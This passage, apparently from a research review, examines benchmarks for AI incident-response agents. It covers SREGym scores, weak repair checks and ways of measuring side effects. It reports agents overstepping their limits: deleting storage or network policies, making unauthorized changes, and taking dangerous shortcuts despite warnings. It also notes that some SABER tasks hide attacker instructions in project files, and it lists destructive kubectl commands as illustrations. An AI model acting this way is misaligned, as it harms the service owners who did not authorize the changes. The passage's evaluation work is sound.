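| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 38.5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
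| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 33.3% | 59.0% | 17.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 25.6% | 41.0% | 15.4% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.8% | 10.3% |

The fall comes from the kinds of failure involved, such as hardware errors and retry storms, rather than from the problems being new to the benchmark. SREGym's other 43 new problems involve familiar kinds of failure in other programs, and agents handled them about as well as the ported ones. Claude Code did better on them, with 70.5% end-to-end success.

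Claude Code's decline on the new failures was entirely in diagnosis. It repaired 74.4% of them (29 of 39 runs), compared with 71.6% of the ported problems, but 18 of those 29 repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Metastable failures are part of the explanation, because agents sometimes ended them without discovering the hidden resource limit.

Thirteen problems are too few for precise figures. When the researchers added noise, Claude Code's end-to-end success on these problems rose from 28.2% (11 runs) to 48.7% (19 runs). There is no obvious reason why unrelated disturbances would make an incident easier, so chance probably accounts for much of the increase. The drop in success from the ported problems to these is more convincing because it appears in every combination, but its size is uncertain.

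No agent suspected the disk in the disk-error problem, so none of the nine noise-free runs can count as an end-to-end success. The agents blamed the application or its connections, and repairing those would leave the database on the faulty disk. Because the disk fails intermittently, the database might also run normally for a while after a restart, which could seem to confirm the wrong diagnosis.

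### SREGym-Lite reaches 100%

The models in that experiment date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones do far better on SREGym-Lite. Rachleff and colleagues list the best published end-to-end score for each of seven models that became available in Devin between July and October 2026.

| Model | Agent | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 76.5% |
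| Claude Opus 5 | CloudThinker | 76.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Devin Oncall | 85.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Devin Oncall | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Devin Oncall | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Devin Oncall | 94.1% |

Cognition ran the Devin tests itself and took the other scores from SREGym's public leaderboard on 15 October. Cognition reports that the leaderboard also listed CloudThinker with GPT-6 Astra at 100%, so Devin is not the only agent to have solved the whole set.

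The number of faults in the set has changed. Su and colleagues, who help develop SREGym, used 21 faults from the 4 September version, and by 6 October they were calling that version historical. Rachleff and colleagues give the number as 17 in mid-October. Their percentages fit 17 faults, because 45.1% is 23 successes in 51 runs, or three runs of each fault. With 21 faults, three runs of each could give 44.4% or 46.0%, but nothing in between. The table's scores therefore refer to 17 faults and are not directly comparable with results on the September version.

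Better models seem to account for much of the improvement, although the harness usually changed as well. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 ran in Claude Code, while both of Devin's perfect scores came from a harness built for incident response. CloudThinker allows a cleaner comparison because it was tested with two models. It scored 76.5% with Claude Opus 5 and 100% with GPT-6 Astra, a difference of four faults in 17, though its developers may also have changed the agent between tests.

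SREGym-Lite does not appear to be a collection of SREGym's easiest problems. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 scored 60.7% end to end on the full set, while the newer Sonnet 5 scored 45.1% on SREGym-Lite. A score of 100% is therefore a real advance over the spring results. The agent named the right cause and repaired the system in every run.

### What a perfect score leaves open

A set of 17 faults gives only a rough estimate of an agent's reliability. An agent that fails on one in ten similar faults still has about a one-in-six chance of solving all 17 (0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.17). Readers are more likely to see a perfect score when several developers submit results and they look only at the best one.

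Running the same faults again does little to solve this. Su and colleagues built a diagnosis program around Jev, a model that can only choose from answers supplied to it, and ran it five times on each of the 21 September faults. On each fault, it either passed all five runs or failed all five. The 105 runs therefore provide little more evidence of how it would handle a new fault than 21 runs would have. Agents that write their own commands vary more from run to run, but establishing how widely they can be trusted also requires testing them on more faults, not only repeating the same ones.

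That program also suggests that many of the diagnoses don't need elaborate investigation. Ordinary code gathers the state of the cluster, looks for signs of failure and groups them by component. Jev then picks the likely source and the best evidence. The program passed 76.2% of its diagnoses, took a median of 14.6 seconds, and cost about $0.15 in model fees for all 105 runs. In the webhook case, the code found that the running pod's memory limit differed from its configuration and located the matching webhook, so most of the diagnosis was complete before Jev answered anything. Such code is much easier to write for people who know what kinds of fault to expect. The program also made no repairs, so its score measures only diagnosis.

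A perfect score on one benchmark does not guarantee a high score on another. GPT-6 Astra solved all of SREGym-Lite but was not among the top three models on ITBench-AA a month later, where the third-place model scored only 52.5%. The two benchmarks use different harnesses and scoring rules, so some difference is expected. Rachleff and colleagues themselves write that agents investigating real production systems still stop at the first plausible cause. They added a second agent to Devin to check its reasoning for this mistake.

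The newest agents may still score differently on the full SREGym set, since 17 faults can cover little more than a third of its 47 basic fault types. Clark and colleagues call a high score "necessary but not sufficient evidence" that an agent is safe to use in production.

Agents with equal scores may also differ in ways that the test does not measure. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) re-scored published runs from eight agent benchmarks in programming and data science, and found that much of the apparent saturation came from reducing each run to a pass or a fail. In one repeated test, models with the same pass rate differed more than tenfold on a quantity that the scoring had discarded. The paper did not study SREGym, but the same reasoning applies to it. Two agents that score 100% could differ in how long customers waited, how many failed repairs came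 first, and what else the agents changed. Harder faults would separate the agents by skill but would not measure any of these differences.

### Repairs that nobody carries out

SREGym tests a repair by making the agent carry it out. TraceRoot, the benchmark by Dhatri C and Yashwanth, has the agent repair source code and then replays the failure. A restart or extra memory is less likely to pass this test than to pass a check on alerts, because the defective code would still be there. But the result depends only on whether the failure returns, so TraceRoot cannot distinguish an agent that understood the bug from one that found a working patch by trial and error.

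MicroRemed also tests repairs, but it relies on Chaos Mesh to inject faults, which makes its scores harder to interpret. Once the injected disturbance ends or the agent stops it, the service can recover without any repair to the application. The success rate on such faults may therefore show how well an agent copes with a disturbance, but it is weak evidence that the agent can correct a defect.

In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) instead ask models to propose a fix in writing. They collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, and removed sentences that gave away the cause or the remedy. A model sees the title and a short summary of what went wrong, then writes a root cause and a mitigation, which software compares with what the company's engineers reported. These are real incidents at large companies, which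 none of the live testbeds can offer. But the models can't look anything up, and nobody tries out the fixes they propose.

The comparison measures similarity of wording and meaning, so it can reward useless answers. In one incident, customers could not attach files to support requests because of a change to a load balancer, the component that distributes traffic among servers. Google's engineers switched off attachments and reversed the change. The model blamed a problem in a "backend service, API, or database" and said that engineers had resolved the incident by finding the root cause and implementing a fix. Nobody could act on this answer, but it scored well because it shared phrases such as "file upload" with the official account.

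Tran and colleagues therefore checked a sample by hand. They took 125 incidents and examined the answers from three models.

| Model | Correct causes | Correct mitigations | Average similarity score for mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2% | 39.2% | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.6% | 22.4% | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 26.4% | 16.0% | 76.0 |

The similarity score in the table is BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings. It is averaged over the full datasets from the five companies. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B have almost equal scores, although people judged GPT-4.1's mitigations correct far more often. Overall, 26.4% of the causes and 25.9% of the mitigations were correct, and most of the correct answers lacked detail. Only 8 of the 375 mitigations matched the engineers' account precisely.

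GPT-4.1 proposed a correct mitigation more often than it identified the cause. This resembles the SREGym runs in which agents repaired systems they had misdiagnosed, possibly for a similar reason. Many incidents at large companies end when engineers reverse a recent change, so a model can recommend a reversal without knowing what the change did. But in SREGym, the agent would also have to find the right change and reverse it without breaking anything else.

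These low scores are little evidence about current agents, because the three models are old and even an experienced engineer could rarely identify a particular configuration change from a summary of its effects. Giving GPT-4.1 five similar past incidents raised its mitigation similarity scores by about two to three points on the three datasets with detailed results. This gain may not reflect better fixes, because the examples also show the model how companies phrase their reports.

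A written proposal that closely matches the engineers' account may still fail when someone carries it out. CloudIR-Bench also cannot measure what a wrong proposal would have done to the service, because no service is running.

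## Do the benchmarks measure harm done by remediations?

Most of the benchmarks detect harm only if it leaves part of the system broken when the run ends, but a successful remediation can do harm and still leave everything running. *Beyond Task Completion* (2025), a framework for evaluating agents that manage cloud systems, warns that such agents might appear to perform well while violating policies or skipping verification checks.

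### Six kinds of harm

The incidents in this table are invented, but the commands are ordinary ones, and each could end its incident.

| Harm | Command and reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outage elsewhere | `kubectl scale deployment recommendation --replicas=0`, to free memory for checkout | Checkout works, but recommendations stop |
| Lost data | `kubectl delete pvc` on the storage of a database whose damaged files prevent it from starting | The database can start again, but empty |
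| Lost redundancy | `kubectl scale deployment checkout --replicas=1`, because three copies are using up the database's connections | A single crash now stops checkout |
| Weakened security | `kubectl create clusterrolebinding`, to give administrator rights to a program that lacks one permission | An attacker who takes over that program controls the cluster |
| Extra cost | `kubectl scale deployment frontend --replicas=50`, because pages load slowly | The company pays for capacity it doesn't need |
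| Destroyed evidence | `kubectl delete pod` on a program that has stopped responding | The old pod's local logs disappear before anyone learns what went wrong |

In SREGym, `kubectl delete` made up 5–11% of the commands that changed the system, for every combination of agent and model that Clark and colleagues tested. That share doesn't show how many deletions did harm, because it would count an agent deleting its own temporary container the same as an agent deleting a database's storage.

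The simplest way to look for damage is a general health check of the system's components. In Kubernetes, this usually means checking whether pods are Ready. Kubernetes' *Pod Conditions* defines a Ready pod as one that can serve requests, and a container's readiness depends on a small test, the readiness probe, if the developers have configured one. A database that has lost all its records can still accept connections and pass such a test. The one remaining copy of checkout and all fifty frontends would also pass. A check that every existing pod is Ready would not detect the missing recommendations either, because a program scaled to zero has no pods to check. A check that every program has at least one working pod would detect them.

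A measure of side effects compares what the agent changed with what the repair required. It can detect all six kinds of harm even if nothing is broken, but someone must first decide which changes the repair required.

### What each benchmark checks

*MicroRemed* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a report that names the faulty service and the type of failure. The model writes an Ansible playbook to repair the service, and the benchmark software runs the playbook on a live application. *Introducing o11y-bench* (Grafana Labs, 2026) presents 63 tasks in Grafana, a widely used monitoring tool. Agents query telemetry, investigate incidents and edit the dashboards that engineers read.

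| Benchmark | What the agent can change | Final state checked | Check on unaffected components | Record of temporary damage and forbidden actions | When harm lowers the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Running application | General state of the whole system | Yes, for health | Log of actions and states, but no harm measure | If a service is unhealthy at the end |
| ITBench | Running application | Alerts that began the incident | No | No harm measure | If those alerts are still firing |
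| SREGym | Running application | Injected fault and system health | Partly, for health | Log of commands, but no harm measure | If the system is unhealthy when checked |
| MicroRemed | Running application, through a playbook | Injected fault on the target service | No | No harm measure | If it affects that one check |
| TraceRoot | Source code | Replay of the original failure | Only those the replay uses | No harm measure | If the replay fails |
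| o11y-bench | Dashboards | Saved dashboard and the result of its query | None described | No harm measure described | If the saved result is wrong |
| SRE-Marathon | Running application and source code | Recovery from each fault | Yes, through errors and delays for users | Yes, including out-of-scope actions | Only if the agent attempts a forbidden action |

SRE-Marathon is the only one of the seven benchmarks that reports harm as a separate result, but most kinds of harm don't affect its main score.

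*AIOpsLab* gives the example of a whole-system check that tests whether all services are running. This would probably miss every kind of harm except an outage elsewhere in the system. AIOpsLab also filters shell commands through a security policy before running them, which may prevent some damage but doesn't measure how often agents attempt harmful commands.

Developers could add a measure of side effects to AIOpsLab fairly easily, because the orchestrator already logs each action and the resulting state. The grading function in the paper's sample code receives a trace of the run but uses only the answer and the time taken.

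SREGym's mitigation oracle checks more carefully that the fault is gone, but its check on the rest of the system is also a health check. Clark and colleagues print the code for a sample problem in which a service has the wrong port. The developer supplies the application, a description of the cause, the two oracles and the fault-injection code, but no list of changes the agent may make, so the sample has nothing to compare the agent's other changes with.

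Clark and colleagues warn that a high score alone is not "sufficient evidence that an agent is safe to grant production access". They give good reasons, including the small size of the applications, the simplified noise and the small number of agents they tested. Their reasons do not include side effects, which would remain a problem even in a test that fixed all the others.

MicroRemed has the narrowest check of the live testbeds. Its software checks only whether the fault it injected is gone, although Zhang and colleagues say they verify that the system has fully returned to normal. If the fault overloaded service A's processor, for example, the software inspects only that processor's metrics, so a playbook that also deleted service B would pass. The "100% verification accuracy" that Zhang and colleagues claim for this targeted design can therefore apply only to whether service A's processor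 has recovered. After the check, the software restores the application for the next run, which removes any damage before anyone has measured it.

Repeated attempts can add to this damage. Zhang and colleagues built an agent framework called ThinkRemed, which can inspect the system, write a playbook and try again if the playbook fails. Each new playbook runs on whatever the previous one left behind:

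sₜ₊₁ = E(pₜ, sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the system before attempt t, pₜ is the playbook and E stands for running it. With the model Qwen3-Plus, ThinkRemed repaired 38.9% of faults overall, compared with 30.3% when the model wrote a single playbook without inspecting the system. In some of the extra successes, failed playbooks may have left behind unneeded changes that the final check would not detect.

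However, an agent can repair configuration errors, one of MicroRemed's seven types of failure, because Zhang and colleagues create them by editing the settings directly. Clark and colleagues therefore overstate one criticism of the benchmark when they write that all its faults come from Chaos Mesh, which would leave the agent nothing to repair.

Dhatri C and Yashwanth criticise benchmarks that ignore an agent's "effect on the world", but TraceRoot's replay tests only one such effect. A patch that stopped a crash by skipping a payment check might pass the replay. Programmers usually guard against this by also testing the program's other functions.

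In o11y-bench, the agent can't damage the service, but a broken dashboard could mislead an engineer during the next incident. The grading software inspects the dashboard that the agent saved, runs its query and compares the result with a reference query's result. This is much better than trusting the agent's claim that it fixed the dashboard. Grafana Labs mentions the risk of breaking a dashboard that another engineer depends on, but doesn't describe any check that the agent left other panels unchanged.

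Grafana Labs ranks models by their average score, which is sensible for agents that can change things. It ran 29 model variants three times on each task, for 5,481 trials. It also reports whether a model succeeded at least once in three attempts, but this is a poor guide to safety because the other two attempts may have saved broken dashboards. The choice of measure affects the ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 came first on average with reasoning turned off, but it was more likely to succeed at least once with reasoning set to high.

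*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends giving agents more authority only when evaluation shows both recovery and acceptable side effects at that level of authority. Apart from SRE-Marathon, these benchmarks mainly measure recovery.

### Comparing changes with permissions

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a benchmark of office tasks whose scoring rule developers could adapt to incidents. For each task, the researchers write down in advance which changes the user has authorized. After the run, software extracts every successful change from the log of the agent's actions and calculates

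CD = W \ (A₁ ∪ A₂)

Collateral damage (CD) is the set of changes the agent made (W), excluding those the user authorized (A₁) and a small set of routine bookkeeping changes (A₂).

For example, a user might want to cancel one occurrence of a recurring meeting. If the agent cancels that occurrence and then the whole series, it achieves the goal, but the second cancellation remains in CD. The software checks the goal separately, by replaying the agent's changes on a copy of the initial state. Neither check relies on a model's judgement.

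The same subtraction can be applied to a cluster's state before and after a remediation. Kubernetes constantly makes changes of its own, such as replacing crashed pods, so the formula needs a set for those:

side effects = Δ \ (P ∪ B)

Δ is the set of differences between the two states, P is the set of permitted changes, and B is the set of background changes that should not be attributed to the agent. Suppose an agent responds to the blocked frontend by deleting all three network policies in the namespace and adding four more copies of the frontend. Meanwhile, an advertising pod crashes for an unrelated reason and Kubernetes replaces it.

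| Difference between the two states | Classification |
|---|---|
| `frontend-block-all-ports` is gone | Permitted |
| The Redis store's policy is gone | Side effect |
| The payment program's policy is gone | Side effect |
| The frontend has six copies, up from two | Side effect |
| The advertising program has a new pod | Background |

Customers can shop again and every program is healthy, but the comparison shows three side effects. An agent that deleted only the blocking policy would cause none.

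P should also cover another possible repair, which is adding a policy that allows the frontend's traffic. Permissions are harder to write for incidents than for office tasks, because someone who asks an agent to restore a shop doesn't specify what to change, as they would when asking it to cancel a meeting. But benchmark developers know which fault they injected, so they could start with the changes that would repair it, then add other reasonable repairs that human testers find.

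The number of side effects is a crude measure of harm. In the example, four spare frontends count as much as an unprotected payment program. SABench has the same limitation. According to its paper, it measures whether agents stay within their permissions, but not how severe the consequences are.

Comparing two states also misses temporary damage. If the agent restored the Redis and payment policies before the run ended, both states would contain them, even though the two programs had been exposed in between. A log of the agent's changes, like the one SABench uses, would show the deletions, but it can miss indirect effects. For example, if an agent reserves more memory for one program, Kubernetes may remove another program's pods to make room, and only the state of the cluster would show this. A thorough benchmark would therefore use both a log and a comparison of states, and save the state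 at intervals during the run.

### Unauthorized changes in office tasks

SABench has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The researchers ran 11 models once on each task, for 2,211 runs. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal.

The second figure is easy to misread because it includes 45 tasks with ambiguous requests. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the third-quarter plan, but Alice has sent two with the same subject. The agent should ask which one the user means, so any change it makes before asking is a violation. These tasks have no goal to check, and the software automatically counts the goal as achieved. The published figures imply that ambiguous tasks account for about three quarters of the "successful" runs with unauthorized changes. On the other 156 tasks, only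 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 6.4%).

The rate among all runs of those 156 tasks was 8.4%. More than half of the runs with unauthorized changes therefore also failed to achieve the goal. A test that checked only for success would have marked those runs as failures but would not have revealed the damage.

Incidents can resemble either group of tasks. An agent with two suspicious programs is in a similar position to one with two emails from Alice, except that it can usually investigate further instead of asking. When the cause is clear, the 4.1% figure is the closer comparison. But office work is too different from incident response for either figure to serve as an estimate for incidents.

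Agents made unauthorized changes about twice as often when the target was closely connected to other items. The rate was 22.1% when the target belonged to a structure such as a recurring series, 21.0% when related items were spread across several tools, and 9.4% when the target was mostly independent. Microservices are also closely connected, so the pattern is worrying for incident response, but the researchers describe it as an association because the tasks also differed in other ways.

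A model's success rate was a poor guide to how well it stayed within its permissions. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both achieved the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. The other two models from the SREGym experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, made unauthorized changes in 12.4% and 18.9% of runs in the same test. The three SREGym models probably also caused some side effects in their 2,160 SREGym runs, but nobody has published a count.

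### Dangerous shortcuts in coding workspaces

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a setting closer to incident response. The agents run shell commands in software projects that contain code, settings and sometimes databases. Each of the 716 tasks includes a hazard, and the researchers judge what the agent did to the project as well as what it said.

A run counts as a violation if a command matches a harmful pattern written for that task. It also counts if the agent breaks a general rule, such as those against destroying files, leaking sensitive data or changing access rights without authorization. A language model then looks for harm that these checks missed, and it can add violations but not remove them.

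SABER therefore lists prohibited actions, whereas SABench lists permitted ones. Prohibitions are easier to write and less likely to penalise a harmless change, but they miss damage that nobody foresaw. In the blocked-frontend incident, a rule against deleting databases would not catch an agent that deleted the payment program's network policy. An incident benchmark could reasonably combine the two, with permissions for most changes and a short list of prohibitions for the most serious changes.

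Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest violation rate of the 13 models, at 54.7%, followed by GPT-5.4 at 63.9%. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 84.7%. Hu and colleagues exclude runs in which the agent could not do the task or refused it unnecessarily, so that models don't score better by doing nothing.

In the 186 tasks most relevant to incident response, the request is reasonable and there is no attacker, but the agent can choose a dangerous method, such as resetting a whole database when a targeted change would do or deleting far more files than necessary. Deleting every network policy to unblock one program is the same kind of shortcut. The overall violation rate on the 186 tasks was 68.3%, close to the 70.1% on tasks where an attacker had hidden instructions in the project.

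In another 241 tasks, the project contains a warning, such as a note in its documentation, that the obvious action is unsafe. For example, resetting a database may be routine during development but disastrous in production. The violation rate was highest on these tasks, at 82.5%. An agent on call would need to notice such warnings without being told to look for them.

These rates are much higher than SABench's, but the two benchmarks count different things. SABER leaves out many runs in which the agent achieved little, and it counts some runs in which the agent only recommended an unsafe action. Agents with a shell also have more ways to do damage than agents with an email account. Neither benchmark measures how often agents do damage in ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks likely to lead to it. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

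Changing the harness made little difference to the violation rate. Hu and colleagues reran 100 tasks in three general-purpose harnesses, and the average rate across models stayed between 67.8% and 70.5%. The harness made much more difference to how often agents were incapable of the task or refused unnecessarily, which ranged from 11.3% to 22.1% of runs.

SABER also sorts runs by how they ended. An agent may complete the task safely, complete it harmfully, do harm without completing it, or refuse to continue after doing harm. In 9.0% of its harmful runs, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the danger only after doing the damage. The highest rate of safe completion for any model was 31.0%. SREGym's mitigation rate would count both safe and harmful completions as successes if the fault was gone and the system was healthy.

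### When is damage justified?

A benchmark that penalised every unnecessary change would be too strict for a major outage, when an engineer who can't find the faulty policy may be right to delete all the policies for a few minutes. To score such decisions, a benchmark needs to compare the damage an agent does with the damage it prevents.

In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a related judgement, how people choose between plans for recovering from harm that an agent has caused. They collected 1,130 comparisons between written plans. Raters scored each plan on eight qualities, including speed, thoroughness, focus on the core problem, avoidance of new harm and prevention of a recurrence, and then chose the better plan. The raters tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans, even when these were less thorough or had fewer long-term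 benefits.

This preference for speed and focus doesn't determine which repair is better in the blocked-frontend case. If the agent doesn't yet know the cause, deleting every policy is the fastest repair, but finding and deleting only the faulty one is the most focused.

Two people independently rated 130 of the pairs, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance (kappa = 0.15). Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in what people value. Careless ratings or vague plans could produce the same result, so the figure is weak evidence of how much experienced on-call engineers would disagree.

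Li and colleagues then tested recovery with BackBench, a set of 50 computer tasks that begin after something has gone wrong. In one, an agent has posted a file of sensitive employee information in a company's public chat channel. It has to remove the message, check who still has access, share the file with the right team and explain the mistake. Human judges compared complete runs of different agents on the same task.

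The basic agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another version generated ten plans and chose one with a small model trained on the raters' comparisons. Li and colleagues estimate that judges would prefer this version to the basic one 67% of the time. Although the raters disagreed, their choices therefore contained a useful pattern. But Li and colleagues point out that some harm is irreversible. Deleting a message, for instance, doesn't make people forget what they read.

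For incidents, a benchmark could record the length of the outage and the length of each side effect separately. Suppose that agent A takes 20 minutes to find the policy blocking the frontend and then deletes only that. Agent B deletes all three policies after 5 minutes, continues to investigate and restores the two harmless ones at minute 25. Agent B has shortened the outage by 15 minutes but left two programs exposed for 20 minutes each, or 40 program-minutes in total. A simple way to combine these is

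loss = minutes of outage + w × program-minutes of exposure

where w says how bad a minute of exposure for one program is compared with a minute of outage. Agent A's loss is 20 and agent B's is 5 + 40w, so B did better if w is below 0.375. A shop that loses a lot of money during an outage might choose a lower value, and one that stores card details might choose a higher one. Since reasonable people will disagree about w, the benchmark should publish both durations so that readers can apply their own.

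This approach works only if the run continues after the service has recovered. If the benchmark stopped at minute 5, agent B would have no chance to restore the policies, and nobody could distinguish it from an agent that never intended to. The instructions should also include cleanup as part of the task.

Some damage should be excluded from this trade-off. For example, a benchmark could fail any agent that erases the only copy of a database, however quickly the service recovers. The benchmark should also consider what the agent knew. SREGym already collects a diagnosis before the repair begins, so a grader could excuse a broad temporary fix if the agent had not yet found the cause, but penalise it if the agent had already named the one policy it needed to delete.

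## What happens when faults overlap and harm is recorded?

An engineer on call may face a new failure before the last one is over, without knowing which of them caused the latest alert. SREGym includes some incidents with two faults, but each run starts with a clean system and ends when the agent says it has finished. SRE-Marathon, published in September 2026, leaves an agent in charge of one running system while faults arrive, overlap and disappear. It also measures how often the agent acts on the wrong component and how many customer requests are disrupted.

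### Sixty faults in one run

A run nominally lasts 90 minutes, and the test software injects about sixty faults. Every two minutes, the software calls the agent and gives it all the alerts so far and any files the agent saved during earlier calls. The software removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, whether or not the agent has noticed it. If the faults were evenly spaced and lasted eight minutes on average, about five would be active at any moment.

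The fault schedule advances as the agent makes calls, not with clock time, so every agent faces the same faults in the same order. Deploying a defective program can take minutes, so runs with many such faults last longer than planned.

The researchers wrote or collected 700 faults for three applications: Astronomy Shop, Online Boutique and Train Ticket. Of these faults, 263 are changes to code or configuration that look like ordinary work. For a code fault, the researchers design a new feature or a tidier version of existing code that rests on a wrong assumption. In one example, a new price check reads only the whole-number part of a price, so it rejects anything that costs less than a dollar. The researchers discard a change if it fails only for some artificial input.

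They also test each change on a live system and compare the five minutes before it with the five minutes after. The expected error message must appear only after the change, and the application must keep serving requests. The change must also cause a restart, at least four server errors a minute, or at least ten new error messages a minute in the logs. These changes go through the same build pipeline that agents can use for repairs, so an agent can restore the previous version or submit corrected code.

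Agents have 19 tools. Ten are read-only, one files incident reports, and eight restart programs, roll them back, change settings or the number of copies, or prepare and release patches. To use any of these eight for something other than a restart, the agent must name an incident it has already reported.

These agents have much less freedom than SREGym's, which can run any kubectl command. None of their tools can delete a database's storage or a network policy, which prevents some of the worst damage but may also prevent some repairs. For example, the catalogue includes a network policy that isolates a service, and the tools offer no obvious way to remove it.

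### Credit for three stages

The software checks three things about each fault i after the run, without using a model as a judge:

- aᵢ = 1 if the agent correlated the fault, meaning that it reported an incident containing one of the fault's alerts. Each incident can count for only one fault, so an agent gains little by putting every alert into one report.
- bᵢ = 1 if the agent located the fault by naming both the faulty service and the responsible artifact, such as a particular setting or version. The names must match a list of accepted answers.
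- cᵢ = 1 if the agent repaired the fault, which normally means that its symptom went away after the agent acted and stayed away until the software removed the fault.

The main result is the Marathon-Score. For N faults it is

score = 100 × p × (1/N) × Σ (aᵢ + aᵢbᵢ + aᵢbᵢcᵢ) / 3

Here p is 1 if the agent attempted no forbidden operation, and one attempt reduces it to ½. The order of the steps matters because the score uses products, so a repair earns nothing unless the agent also correlated and located the fault. The researchers illustrate the score with four faults.

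| Fault | Correlated? | Located? | Repaired? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by a rollback that held | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | No, right service but wrong artifact | No, it failed again after a restart | 1/3 |
| 3 | No, its alert is in fault 2's incident | No | No, it ended only when the software removed it | 0 |
| 4 | No | No | No, its symptom never appeared and nobody corrected the artifact | 0 |

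The score is 100 × (1 + 1/3) / 4, or 33.3. If the agent had also attempted one forbidden operation, the score would be 16.7, even if the software blocked the attempt. An agent that correlated all four faults and then did nothing would also score 33.3.

### Two measures of harm

Intervention risk is the share of an agent's actions that it should not have taken:

risk = (out-of-scope actions + forbidden attempts) / (executed actions + forbidden attempts)

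An action is out of scope if it touches something unaffected by the incident the agent named. The researchers measure each fault on its own in advance to find out what it affects. In their example, the agent carries out ten actions, two of them out of scope, and attempts one forbidden operation, so its risk is (2 + 1) / (10 + 1), or 0.273.

The degradation level measures what happens to customers. Let q be the number of requests per second at the application's entry point, e the share that fail and ℓ the share that are too slow. Then

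D = ∫ min(1, e + ℓ) × q dt

degradation level = D with the agent / D with no agent

D is roughly the number of requests that went badly. Suppose a service receives ten requests a second, and the share that go badly rises steadily from 0 to 0.2 over one minute and falls steadily back to 0 over the next. On average, one request a second goes badly for 120 seconds, so D is 120. If the same faults make 240 requests go badly without an agent, the degradation level is 120/240, or 50%. If D were 300 with the agent, the level would be 125%, and customers would have been better off without the agent.

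This measure captures temporary damage, but not harm that customers don't feel. For example, if an agent removed an affected program's spare copies, neither measure would record the loss unless the last copy performed poorly or crashed.

Out-of-scope actions and degradation do not affect the Marathon-Score. In the four-fault example, the two out-of-scope actions did not lower the agent's score, and it would score the same with a degradation level of 50% or 125%. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for its 20 repair tasks. An agent that changes anything outside a task's permitted scope fails, even if the service recovers.

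### Most of the credit is for sorting alerts

The researchers tested ten methods. One of them, Runbook, uses no model at all. It opens an incident for each program that its alerts name and looks up a standard action in a table: it rolls a program back for errors or slow responses, adds copies if none are available, and restarts it for most other problems. The researchers ran the other nine methods with two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, for a total of 19 combinations. Each combination had one run on each application. These are some of the averages:

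| Method | Model | Marathon-Score | Faults repaired | Intervention risk | Degradation level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 41.3 | 1.7% | 0.014 | 92.1% |
| Runbook | None | 33.5 | 2.4% | 0.028 | 111.0% |
| Keep-agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.3 | 1.7% | 0 | 84.5% |
| ORBIT | Kimi K2.5 | 25.6 | 0 | No actions | 92.8% |
| ReAct | Kimi K2.5 | 25.4 | 0.6% | 0.217 | 86.9% |
| RAG | Kimi K2.5 | 23.5 | 0 | 0.015 | 150.5% |
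| OpsMem | GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.0 | 0 | 0 | 77.4% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.4 | 2.3% | 0.104 | 85.6% |
| ReAct | GPT-5.6 Luna | 16.3 | 0 | 0.349 | 100.8% |

No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. Only Keep-agent completed all three stages for any fault, and it did so three times in total. Its best score was 41.3, with about 26 points from correlating alerts, 15 from locating faults and only 0.2 from repairs. ORBIT never changed the system, yet with Kimi K2.5 it scored slightly higher than ReAct, which repaired one fault in its three runs.

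Much of Keep-agent's advantage comes from Keep, an open-source tool that groups alerts by fixed rules, such as which program they name. RAG uses the same model prompt, retrieves the same telemetry and produces the same kind of plan, but its model has to group the alerts itself. With Kimi K2.5, Keep-agent correlated 77.5% of faults and RAG 42.6%. Runbook also relies on rules and came second, which suggests that these models add little to the early stages unless some structure is already there.

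As a run went on, the agents mostly wrote more reports. With Kimi K2.5, ReAct's reports rose from 3.9 to 35.5 per call, while its queries rose only from 8.9 to 13.8. ReAct starts a new conversation at every call and carries over only the alerts and the incidents it opened, so it has more to report each time as the list of incidents grows. ORBIT keeps its notes between calls, but its reports still rose from 13.3 to 152.2 per call. In the last ten minutes, only RAG and Keep-agent tried to change something at least once per call on average.

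When agents acted, they usually chose the right service but the wrong remedy. Restarting a program, for example, does not fix a price check that rejects cheap products. With Kimi K2.5, 44 of ReAct's 46 actions were on services with a live fault that it never repaired, as were 28 of OpenSRE's 30. More than half of Runbook's 179 actions were also on a service with a live fault, but only four were on one that it later repaired.

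### Two rollbacks

The researchers describe two runs in which a program was set to use a bad version of its software. The correct repair in both was to roll the program back.

In Online Boutique, the fault hit the checkout program at minute 62, while four other faults were active. Keep-agent grouped the relevant alerts, identified the program and the bad version, and rolled it back at minute 65. Checkout had recovered by minute 70, before the software removed the fault at minute 72, so Keep-agent earned full credit.

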